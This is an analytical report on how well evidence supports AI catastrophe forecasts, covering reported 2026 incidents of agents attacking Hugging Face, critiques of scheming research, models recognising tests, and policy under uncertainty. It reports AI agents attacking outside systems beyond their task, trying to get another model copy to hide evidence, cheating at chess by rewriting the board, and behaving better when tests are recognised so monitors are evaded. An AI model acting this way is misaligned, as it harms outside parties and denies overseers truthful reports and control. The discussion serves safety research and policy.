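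These incidents show that existing agents sometimes attack real outside systems while pursuing a task, that many agents can take part, and that the barriers around a test can fail. They happened without an invented story to provoke them, and they are stronger evidence on these points than a laboratory demonstration in which every target is fake.

These incidents don't establish how often agents behave this way. One incident in a thousand tests would mean something very different from one in a million, and companies would have to publish the number of comparable tests for anyone to work out the rate. The agents were also taking part in hacking exercises, so the incidents reveal much less about agents doing ordinary office work. It is hard to know whether an agent treated a target as real or as part of the exercise. An attack on a company's servers is also far less serious than an irreversible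 loss of control.

In its June evaluation, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. This late discovery weakens the case for relying on OpenAI's monitoring, though a single case does not prove that the monitoring was poor.

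### Lessons from talking apes

Most evidence of AI misbehaviour comes from situations that researchers arranged. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares some of this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They do not deny that AI could "scheme", meaning secretly pursue goals its makers did not intend, but they think many researchers have claimed too much.

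A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This delighted her trainers, but nobody had counted how often she produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. In his most famous sentence, Nim used 16 signs to demand an orange repeatedly. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

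Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that studies lack controls. Researchers have told models to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, then reported the resulting hesitation as resistance to shutdown. A model given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend might hesitate just as much, and until somebody tests this, the shutdown result may be evidence only of confusion.

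Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies only partly to a chess study in which researchers said that two models often cheated against a strong opponent. One model, o3, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which the critics accept as good evidence. The evidence is weaker for the other model, which did so in only 8% of games. The study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, though these might just have been bad moves.

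A researcher whose experiments they criticised accepted much of this, but replied that the need for controls depends on the purpose. Measuring how often a model misbehaves requires controls, because an experimenter can easily produce any rate of misbehaviour by asking for it. But one clear violation is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. This seems right, provided that nobody later cites the violation as evidence of a general tendency.

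Researchers also disagree about which words to use for a model's behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "willing" and "understands", because a model can play many parts, and an actor who plays a gangster is not one. One reply is that users deal with the part the model plays, so it is reasonable to describe that character's aims. An agent playing a thief can empty a real bank account if it has access to one, so for predicting harm, the choice of words matters less than whether the behaviour recurs.

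Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models are getting cleverer every few months, unlike the apes. A demonstration that is weak evidence about today's model may still show testers what to look for in the next one. Summerfield and colleagues also single out the original study of emergent misalignment as an example of careful testing, so their criticism does not apply to some of the most worrying results.

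### Models that recognise tests

The apes at least did not know they were in an experiment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then test results can improve from one generation to the next while the model's behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. Suppose that a model misbehaves 10% of the time in situations that it treats as real, but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises a share r of all tests, and never mistakes ordinary use for a test, testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

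$$0.10 \times (1 - r).$$

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% |

A developer who saw the second column fall over four generations would naturally think that training had worked. Because that conclusion could be wrong, METR would become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies. It had observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says an ordinary test before release cannot show whether models are improving or only getting better at evading the monitors, because outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the difference.

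In one experiment, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that this does not show that a model knows when it is itself being tested. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

They are right about what the experiment shows. But the problem in the table can arise without self-knowledge, if a model's behaviour depends on features that are more common in tests than in ordinary use, such as a fictional company with unusually tidy files. The opposite error can occur if a model treats a contrived scenario as fiction and plays a villain, behaving worse than it would in ordinary use. Testers can look for either error by making a test more or less realistic and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

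### Extending a result to the next model

METR has been unusually explicit about how it extends test results from one model to later ones. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, METR checked whether the conditions for that judgement still held. It found no risky change in the model's design, in what the model could access or in what its training rewarded, and the measured time horizon was on trend. A critic can dispute any of these conditions much more easily than a general statement that current models seem safe.

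Each condition can fail. A change in design may even make the testing method fail. The model that scored 0.001 in the study by Domingues and colleagues has an unusual structure, and their form of fine-tuning adjusted one important component in only 16 of its 64 layers. The score may be low because the model resists emergent misalignment, or because the training didn't reach the parts that matter. Someone who took it as evidence that newer models are safer could be badly mistaken.

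The inference can also fail when the kind of task changes. On METR's software tasks, the time a human needs is a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite other studies that found it a poor guide for questions about videos and for a broad range of paid work. A forecast that AI will soon do a month's worth of programming therefore does not imply that it will soon do a month's worth of nursing or management, or carry out a month-long secret takeover of a company.

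Findings from existing systems become less reliable when applied to models further in the future. If a finding has a 90% chance of carrying over from one generation of models to the next, and each step is independent, it has only a 59% chance of still holding after five generations. Researchers can avoid most of this loss by repeating the test on every new model, so that they never extrapolate more than one step. But if a new model would be dangerous to test, they have to rely on results from the last model that was safe to test, and the new model may differ from it in the abilities that make it dangerous.

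## Can the field find its own mistakes?

A researcher who applies a result to a model it doesn't hold for may not notice, so someone else has to catch the mistake. A blogger outside the project found faults in the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, and nobody pointed out the gap in the Brookhaven collider's safety argument until the machine had run for five years. How quickly a field corrects its mistakes depends on who works in it, where they publish and who pays them, as well as on their methods.

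### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on the values of a small group. They call this group's outlook techno-utopian. It combines the beliefs that people should be able to move beyond their present biology, that a future with more happy beings is better, and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

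Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people share this outlook. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular moral view may still be correct, but object that it can change a risk estimate without readers noticing. Suppose two researchers both expect a 2% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of permanent stagnation. If only one of them counts stagnation as an existential catastrophe, that researcher will report an existential risk of 5% and the other will report 2%. Journalists have often reported the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

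Carlsmith avoided much of this problem by making the moral judgement a separate premise. He gave a 95% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. A reader who thinks the chance is only 50% can substitute that figure, which lowers the overall risk estimate from 5% to 2.7%. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly separates each side's moral premises from its definitions, factual claims and causal claims.

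Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction. This would take little effort and seems right. Their objection to treating AI as a top priority is less convincing. They say researchers rank speculative dangers highly because nobody can rule out the stories about them, and that a field searching for one hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They prefer a ranking based more on evidence. But in 2010 such a ranking would have put AI near the bottom no matter how dangerous it was going to be, because there was almost nothing to measure.

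### Who ends up giving the estimates

Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and Cremer and Kemp note that much of the field's money comes from very rich donors. People in such a small community hear the same arguments, but selection would distort their estimates even if they didn't influence each other.

Suppose that, among everyone able to do the research, one person in ten puts the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%, so the average is 2.9%. If the worried people are 20 times as likely as the rest to go into AI safety, they make up 69% of that field, and its average estimate is 14%. If the worried people are a quarter as likely as the rest to join an AI company, the average estimate among its staff is 1.5%. Surveying more people from either group would not remove the difference.

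People may have joined the field because they studied the arguments for AI risk and found them good, so their worry isn't necessarily a sign of bias. To check, researchers could ask students for their estimates of the risk before they specialize, and again some years later. They could also pay randomly chosen computer scientists to study the arguments on both sides.

AI companies have a more direct conflict of interest. A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, decides which results to publish, and earns money when the model goes on sale. It could be biased toward understating risks, because a frightening result may delay a release, or toward overstating them, because such a result may also advertise how powerful the product is.

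### Sixteen papers

Journals are supposed to catch mistakes by sending papers to independent referees. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues set out to count the peer-reviewed research on those risks. They searched three databases in August 2020 and found 97 different articles. They removed those that did not meet their criteria and added five from bibliographies, which left 16.

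Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of model, two examined existing laws or risk standards, and one was a survey of people's perceptions. Only three described what the AI system in question would do. McLean and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because most methods of risk assessment start from a description of the system's tasks and goals. They also found that fewer than a third of the 314 sources in an earlier review of catastrophic risks from AGI were peer-reviewed journal articles.

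These counts make the field look smaller than it was. McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, although they acknowledge that computer scientists normally publish new research at conferences. They also searched more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so their counts are a poor guide to how much research exists now.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) gives a more favourable history. Alan Turing admitted in his paper on machine intelligence that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. In the 2000s, researchers began to reason about AI with decision theory and probability, and after about 2014 they ran more and more experiments. The field's methods improved, but that doesn't mean it gained independent critics.

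Academic publication does not guarantee accuracy either. According to Burden's chapter, the computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. But the caption to the accompanying chart gives a doubling time of 5.7 months until around 2015 and 9.9 months after that. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold in a year, while doubling every 9.9 months means growing 2.3-fold. Anyone who compared the text with the caption could have caught the discrepancy.

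Forum posts and preprints sometimes receive closer scrutiny than journal articles do. The critic of *AI 2027* examined the simulation behind the forecast, which few referees would have time to do. But nobody assigns readers to a forum post, so an obscure one may get no scrutiny. Those who do read a post often share its author's assumptions, and the author can ignore their criticism, whereas a journal editor can insist on a reply.

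### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Another remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. FRI wanted to know why experts and superforecasters had disagreed so much in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

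FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition did not depend on anyone's vision of a good future.

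Participants debated on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% | 3% |
| Sceptics, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% | 2% |
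| Concerned, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% | 65% |
| Concerned, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% | 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. FRI had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, so it can't tell how much of the small change came from the debate.

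If the design favoured either side, it was probably the concerned one. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants, and the sceptics' reading list included essays by the grant-maker's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. The sceptics still hardly changed their minds. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, because in a survey at the end each side could state the other's best arguments well. However, FRI chose people with extreme views, which made the gap larger than it would be between two researchers picked at random.

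The project did find where the two groups disagreed. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned, but they differed on what would follow and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When FRI asked about the next thousand years, and also counted a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

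The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was for large mammals on most continents. Neither side could point to an experiment that would show which starting point was better.

### Why no single question closed the gap

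Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change people's estimates for 2100. FRI collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each side, FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

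Such a small effect is less surprising in the light of some arithmetic. Let U be an existential catastrophe and C the event that the question asks about. A consistent forecaster's estimate must satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C).$$

A sceptic who puts U at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise her estimate to 1%. The formula also means each person expects her estimate to stay the same on average. If two people agree on how likely C is, they must also expect the gap between them to stay the same on average, provided the same person remains the more worried one.

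Suppose a concerned participant gives the dangerous finding a 60% chance, and would put the risk at 35% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. Her current estimate of the risk is therefore 25%. A sceptic gives the finding a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 0.3% if it happened and 0.05% if it didn't, so his estimate is 0.1%. The gap between them is 24.9 percentage points. If the finding's true chance is 20%, the average gap after 2030 will be 14.9 points, mostly because the concerned participant will probably have lowered her estimate. If the true chance is 60%, the average gap will be 24.8 points.

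Answering a question can therefore reduce people's disagreement about the catastrophe, on average, only if they also disagree about the answer. In the earlier tournament, the experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term developments. FRI also did not ask for estimates that assumed several surprising answers at once, so a combination of questions might explain more of the disagreement than any single one.

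The answers to some questions would still change individual minds. For at least half of each group, FRI found a question at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. In FRI's example of such a question, a person who puts the risk at 25% sees a one-in-five chance that the answer will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. The most informative questions for concerned participants were about progress in alignment research, while those for sceptics were about lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking by real systems.

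Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took such a change as a sign of new evidence, since people they trusted would have had a reason for it. Participants might also follow their friends, in which case a few prominent people could shift the whole field's estimates without any new evidence.

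Adversarial collaborators in other fields can often test their rival theories directly. In psychology, Bowes (2025) tested three hypotheses about political ideology and rigid beliefs in two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total. Even where experiments are possible, few collaborators give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars questioned reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. FRI's project clarified its participants' disagreement but did not resolve it, and perhaps nobody should have expected them to converge, since they had no experiment to run.

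### Corrections on the record

Registering predictions and measures in advance has had more effect on conclusions. For example, emergent misalignment in GPT-4o appeared much less often on questions that researchers had registered than on questions they had picked for their interesting answers. In a study that tested novices in a biology laboratory, the group using a language model was ahead on some steps but not on the main measure. Without registration, the researchers could have led with those steps instead.

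Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) project stated in advance what they would believe if each event happened, and FRI worked out what they would believe if it did not. *adversarial-collab*, FRI's public collection of code and data, contains these forecasts under the participants' aliases. In 2030, FRI could return to the same people and check whether the events that had happened changed their estimates as they said they would.

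AI risk researchers have also corrected themselves in public. *AI 2027* later moved one of its median dates by more than two years, and Turner withdrew some of his claims about power. In both cases the models were explicit and published, so critics could say exactly what was wrong. Changes in broader views are much less well documented. Carlsmith, for example, more than doubled his overall risk estimate without saying which premises had changed.

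An earlier example had larger consequences. Burden describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later stopped trying to hasten such systems and worked on their dangers instead, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, but Burden says it is unclear exactly when this major change of view happened. A dated statement of what changed his mind would have let others check whether the same reasons applied to them.

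### Letting outsiders look

Corrections like these depend on access to evidence, and AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. Hugging Face could observe the attack on its own machines, but investigators had to examine the agents themselves to estimate how many had joined and what they were apparently trying to learn.

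The incident and its investigation gave people good reason to change their conclusions about OpenAI's safeguards. Weeks earlier, METR itself had found the company's monitoring somewhat reassuring. An outside investigator can also publish an embarrassing finding that a company's own staff might hesitate to write down.

Air accident investigators usually have a legal right to the records they need. METR, a non-profit, has no such right, so it depends on companies to cooperate, and it may have to consider whether a harsh report would lead them to refuse access next time. Investigations also tend to follow incidents that somebody noticed. If an agent misbehaves inside a company and harms no outsider, the public may never learn of it.

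The sceptics in FRI's project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. An easy way to test whether such evidence changes minds would be to ask them for new estimates after the July attack and compare these with the conditional forecasts they gave in 2023.

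## Should governments act on evidence of this kind?

In 2030, sceptics and concerned experts may still disagree about the risk, but governments have to decide before then what AI companies may do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that scoring could expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance of extinction.

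### The case against using the estimates

A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by counting similar events in the past, by reasoning from a theory they both accept, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk well enough by counting past cases, and comparing a driver with a different group might change their estimates by about 20%. Choosing which cases to count is harder in politics. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent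 AI or would lose control of it.

There is also no theory from which to calculate the risks of advanced AI, as astronomers can use physics to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth. Some AI researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

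That leaves expert judgement, which varies enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies may find such guesses helpful, but they hold governments to a higher standard because a government has to justify its use of power to the people it restricts. If it stops companies from publishing models that anyone can download, the people who lose out can fairly ask for a better reason than a number nobody can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor believe a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

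This objection would apply even if the estimates happened to be right, but it does not clearly favour leaving companies alone. A company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can reject the company's belief that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but governments could instead put it on whoever creates the danger, as regulators do with new medicines.

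They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The question seems fair, since their scepticism about numbers should apply to their own prediction too.

### Doing nothing also needs a reason

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticises the argument that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. He was replying to Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press either, and that people should go ahead with AI.

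Alexander imagines that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but hardly anyone would conclude that it was safe. Past frequencies do not settle such questions, because each side can pick the cases that suit it. It is reassuring that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming has wiped out humanity. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species arose from one of our ancestors, and says that the newcomers wiped out the older species every time.

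He goes too far when he adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This rule would give a 50% chance each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", which adds up to 150% even though at most one of them can be true. Ignorance doesn't justify either a high or a low estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do something about the risk, so they do not commit Alexander's fallacy. But a government that rejects a precaution because the risk is too uncertain is still acting as if the risk were too small to justify the precaution.

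The philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Doctors in an emergency department treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one would be much worse. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial airliners, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

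One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, because anyone can invent a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. His reply relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, but it holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as nobody has good grounds for calling the risk tiny. This supports investigating the risk more than banning the technology, since an unnecessary investigation wastes much less than an unnecessary ban.

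### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose that a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk, where the risk is a probability p of losing L. The expected benefit is p × f × L, so the measure pays for itself if

$$p > \frac{C}{fL}.$$

If the measure costs 1 and cuts the risk of losing 1,000 by a fifth, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. That threshold lies between the median estimates of the superforecasters (0.38%) and the AI experts (3%) in the 2022 tournament, so the two groups should disagree about the measure. The table shows how the threshold changes if the loss is smaller or larger.

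| Possible loss | Break-even probability | Expected benefit at 0.38% | Expected benefit at 3% | Who should support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.08 | 0.6 | Neither group |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.76 | 6 | The experts only |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 7.6 | 60 | Both groups |

Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The measure in the middle row would then cost $100 billion, and the one in the bottom row $10 billion. Extinction would presumably be much worse than losing a year's output, so officials could justify a cheap and effective measure without knowing which group is right.

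The calculation becomes less useful as the loss grows without limit. Some people count every life that extinction would prevent, including those of people who might be born millions of years from now. The break-even probability then falls almost to zero, so the formula justifies nearly any precaution that might help. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God even if the chance that he exists is tiny, because the reward would be infinite.

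The cost and the probability have to cover the same period. If the measure costs 1 every year until 2100, it costs more than 70 in total, and the break-even probability in the bottom row rises above 3.5%. Neither group's median would then be high enough to justify the measure.

People may also disagree about whether a measure works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a restriction removes a fifth of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds a fifth, perhaps by driving the research to less careful countries. On average it removes only 4%, and the break-even probability for a loss of 1,000 rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. If the two effects are equally likely, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the measure. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, that counts against restrictions even if the experts' 3% is correct.

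Another reader of their essay pointed out that forecasts usually account for what people will do about the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth but felt sure that engineers would deflect it, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that figure. A forecaster may likewise give extinction a 0.38% chance partly because she expects governments to regulate AI. Officials need her estimate of the risk without the measure they are considering, but researchers rarely ask for it in surveys.

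### Waiting for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by Yoshua Bengio and a large international team, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding whether to act now or wait until they know more. If they act on limited evidence, their measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

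Bengio and colleagues changed the wording in the 2026 edition. They now warn that acting too early can be worse than unnecessary, because it can entrench ineffective measures or even do harm. They also attribute the dilemma less to sudden leaps in AI than to how slowly evidence about its effects appears. This makes waiting less attractive, because a study may be out of date by the time it is finished.

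In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe, though they admit that early precautions are more likely to backfire. They propose working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the abilities involved. This is reasonable as long as someone is collecting that evidence.

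*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments can demand too much evidence before they regulate. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI models in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, a group of 17 researchers, including Narayanan, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cautions that evidence is far from certain to inform policy at all.

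Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is lopsided, because companies decide what to disclose about their own systems and researchers study what they can easily measure. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before the disaster. They add that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to "take no action" on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence."

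The history of tobacco shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that they are misusing it now. By 1965 researchers had compared the death rates of large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and nobody has similar evidence about extinction from AI. Casper and colleagues are more convincing when they distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner.

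They list 15 process measures for AI. For example, governments could make developers register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents and pay for independent risk assessments. Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write down the dangers they find, because lawyers warn them that an opponent could use the document in court. Casper and Mindermann also ask governments to set up reporting by the leading developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that produce more evidence.

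Casper and colleagues call the likely harm from a registration rule "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. This is probably right if the rule applies only to a few large companies, but its scope can grow. The experts who led the drafting of the European Union's safety rules for advanced models assumed the rules would apply to between five and 15 companies. They warn, in a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the law's threshold for computing power could soon cover hundreds of models.

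### Policies that do not depend on one estimate

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems of deep uncertainty, where experts do not agree on the right model or the probabilities. Analysts simulate how a proposed policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions that make it fail badly, then revise it and test it again. They want a policy that works acceptably in nearly all the futures, even if it is not the best in any. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for a climate that might become wetter or drier.

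The table compares three example policies for a possible loss of 1,000. It gives the cost of each policy plus the expected loss that remains, so lower figures are better. The last column shows the largest gap between each policy and the best one for the same level of risk.

| Policy | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% | Furthest behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 3.8 | 30 | 14 |
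| Modest measure (costs 1, removes 20%) | 1.1 | 4.0 | 25 | 9 |
| Strict measure (costs 10, removes 80%) | 10.0 | 10.8 | 16 | 9.9 |

The modest measure is never the best option, but it is never more than 9 behind the best option, so a cautious official could choose it without deciding which estimate is correct.

However, the result depends on which futures the analyst includes. If she leaves out the 3% column as alarmist, doing nothing is best in every remaining column. If she adds a column for a risk of 10%, the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers, the modest measure falls 51 behind and the strict one becomes the most robust. Choosing which futures to include therefore takes much the same judgement as giving them probabilities. The method also suits decisions that people can revise, as when a water agency that guessed wrong builds another reservoir, but nobody can revise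 a policy after extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Only measures with other benefits can pass this stricter test. Better defences against cyberattacks in hospitals, for example, also protect them from ordinary criminals. If that benefit alone covers the cost, the break-even probability of an AI catastrophe is zero. But a policy can pass this test and still do very little if the risk is large. Better hospital security would help against criminals who use chatbots, but probably not much against a superintelligent system that nobody could switch off.

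### What Europe and AI developers have done

The European Union has mostly chosen process rules. Its AI Act sets obligations for companies that sell the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet the safety obligations, and companies can choose whether to sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

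Companies that sign agree to identify, model and estimate the large-scale risks from each AI model, and to judge whether those risks are acceptable. If not, they have to add safeguards and assess the risks again. They also accept that precaution is especially important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Each company has to estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, and may use surveys and combined forecasts to do so. European regulation therefore already includes forecasts, though mainly to predict what models will be able to do, a use that Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

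Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to use at least "the state of the art" in many cases. For loss of control, the state of the art in risk modelling is poor, because modellers have neither a baseline nor a record of past cases. A company could use the best available method and still produce an estimate that nobody has much reason to trust. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research.

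Companies can avoid relying on a precise estimate by setting a threshold in advance. An ordinary threshold triggers extra safeguards when testers find a dangerous ability, whereas a precautionary one triggers them when testers cannot rule it out. To see the difference, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having the ability, and a test would reveal it 80% of the time if it were there. If the test finds nothing and never gives false alarms, the chance that the model has the ability is still

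$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

If the model recognises half of such tests and hides the ability in them, the test reveals it only 40% of the time, and the chance that a model that passes has the ability is about 6%. A developer with an ordinary threshold would release the model in either case. A developer who required a chance below 1% would hold it back and investigate further. The drawback of this caution is that nine out of ten models like this would have been harmless.

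Several developers used a precautionary threshold in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy hardly applies to such decisions, since a company can restrict its own work without public justification. But the people who would suffer if a model escaped or malicious people obtained it have no say in where the company sets its threshold or when it decides its safeguards are good enough. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to check a developer's judgement about acceptable risk before the developer releases a model.
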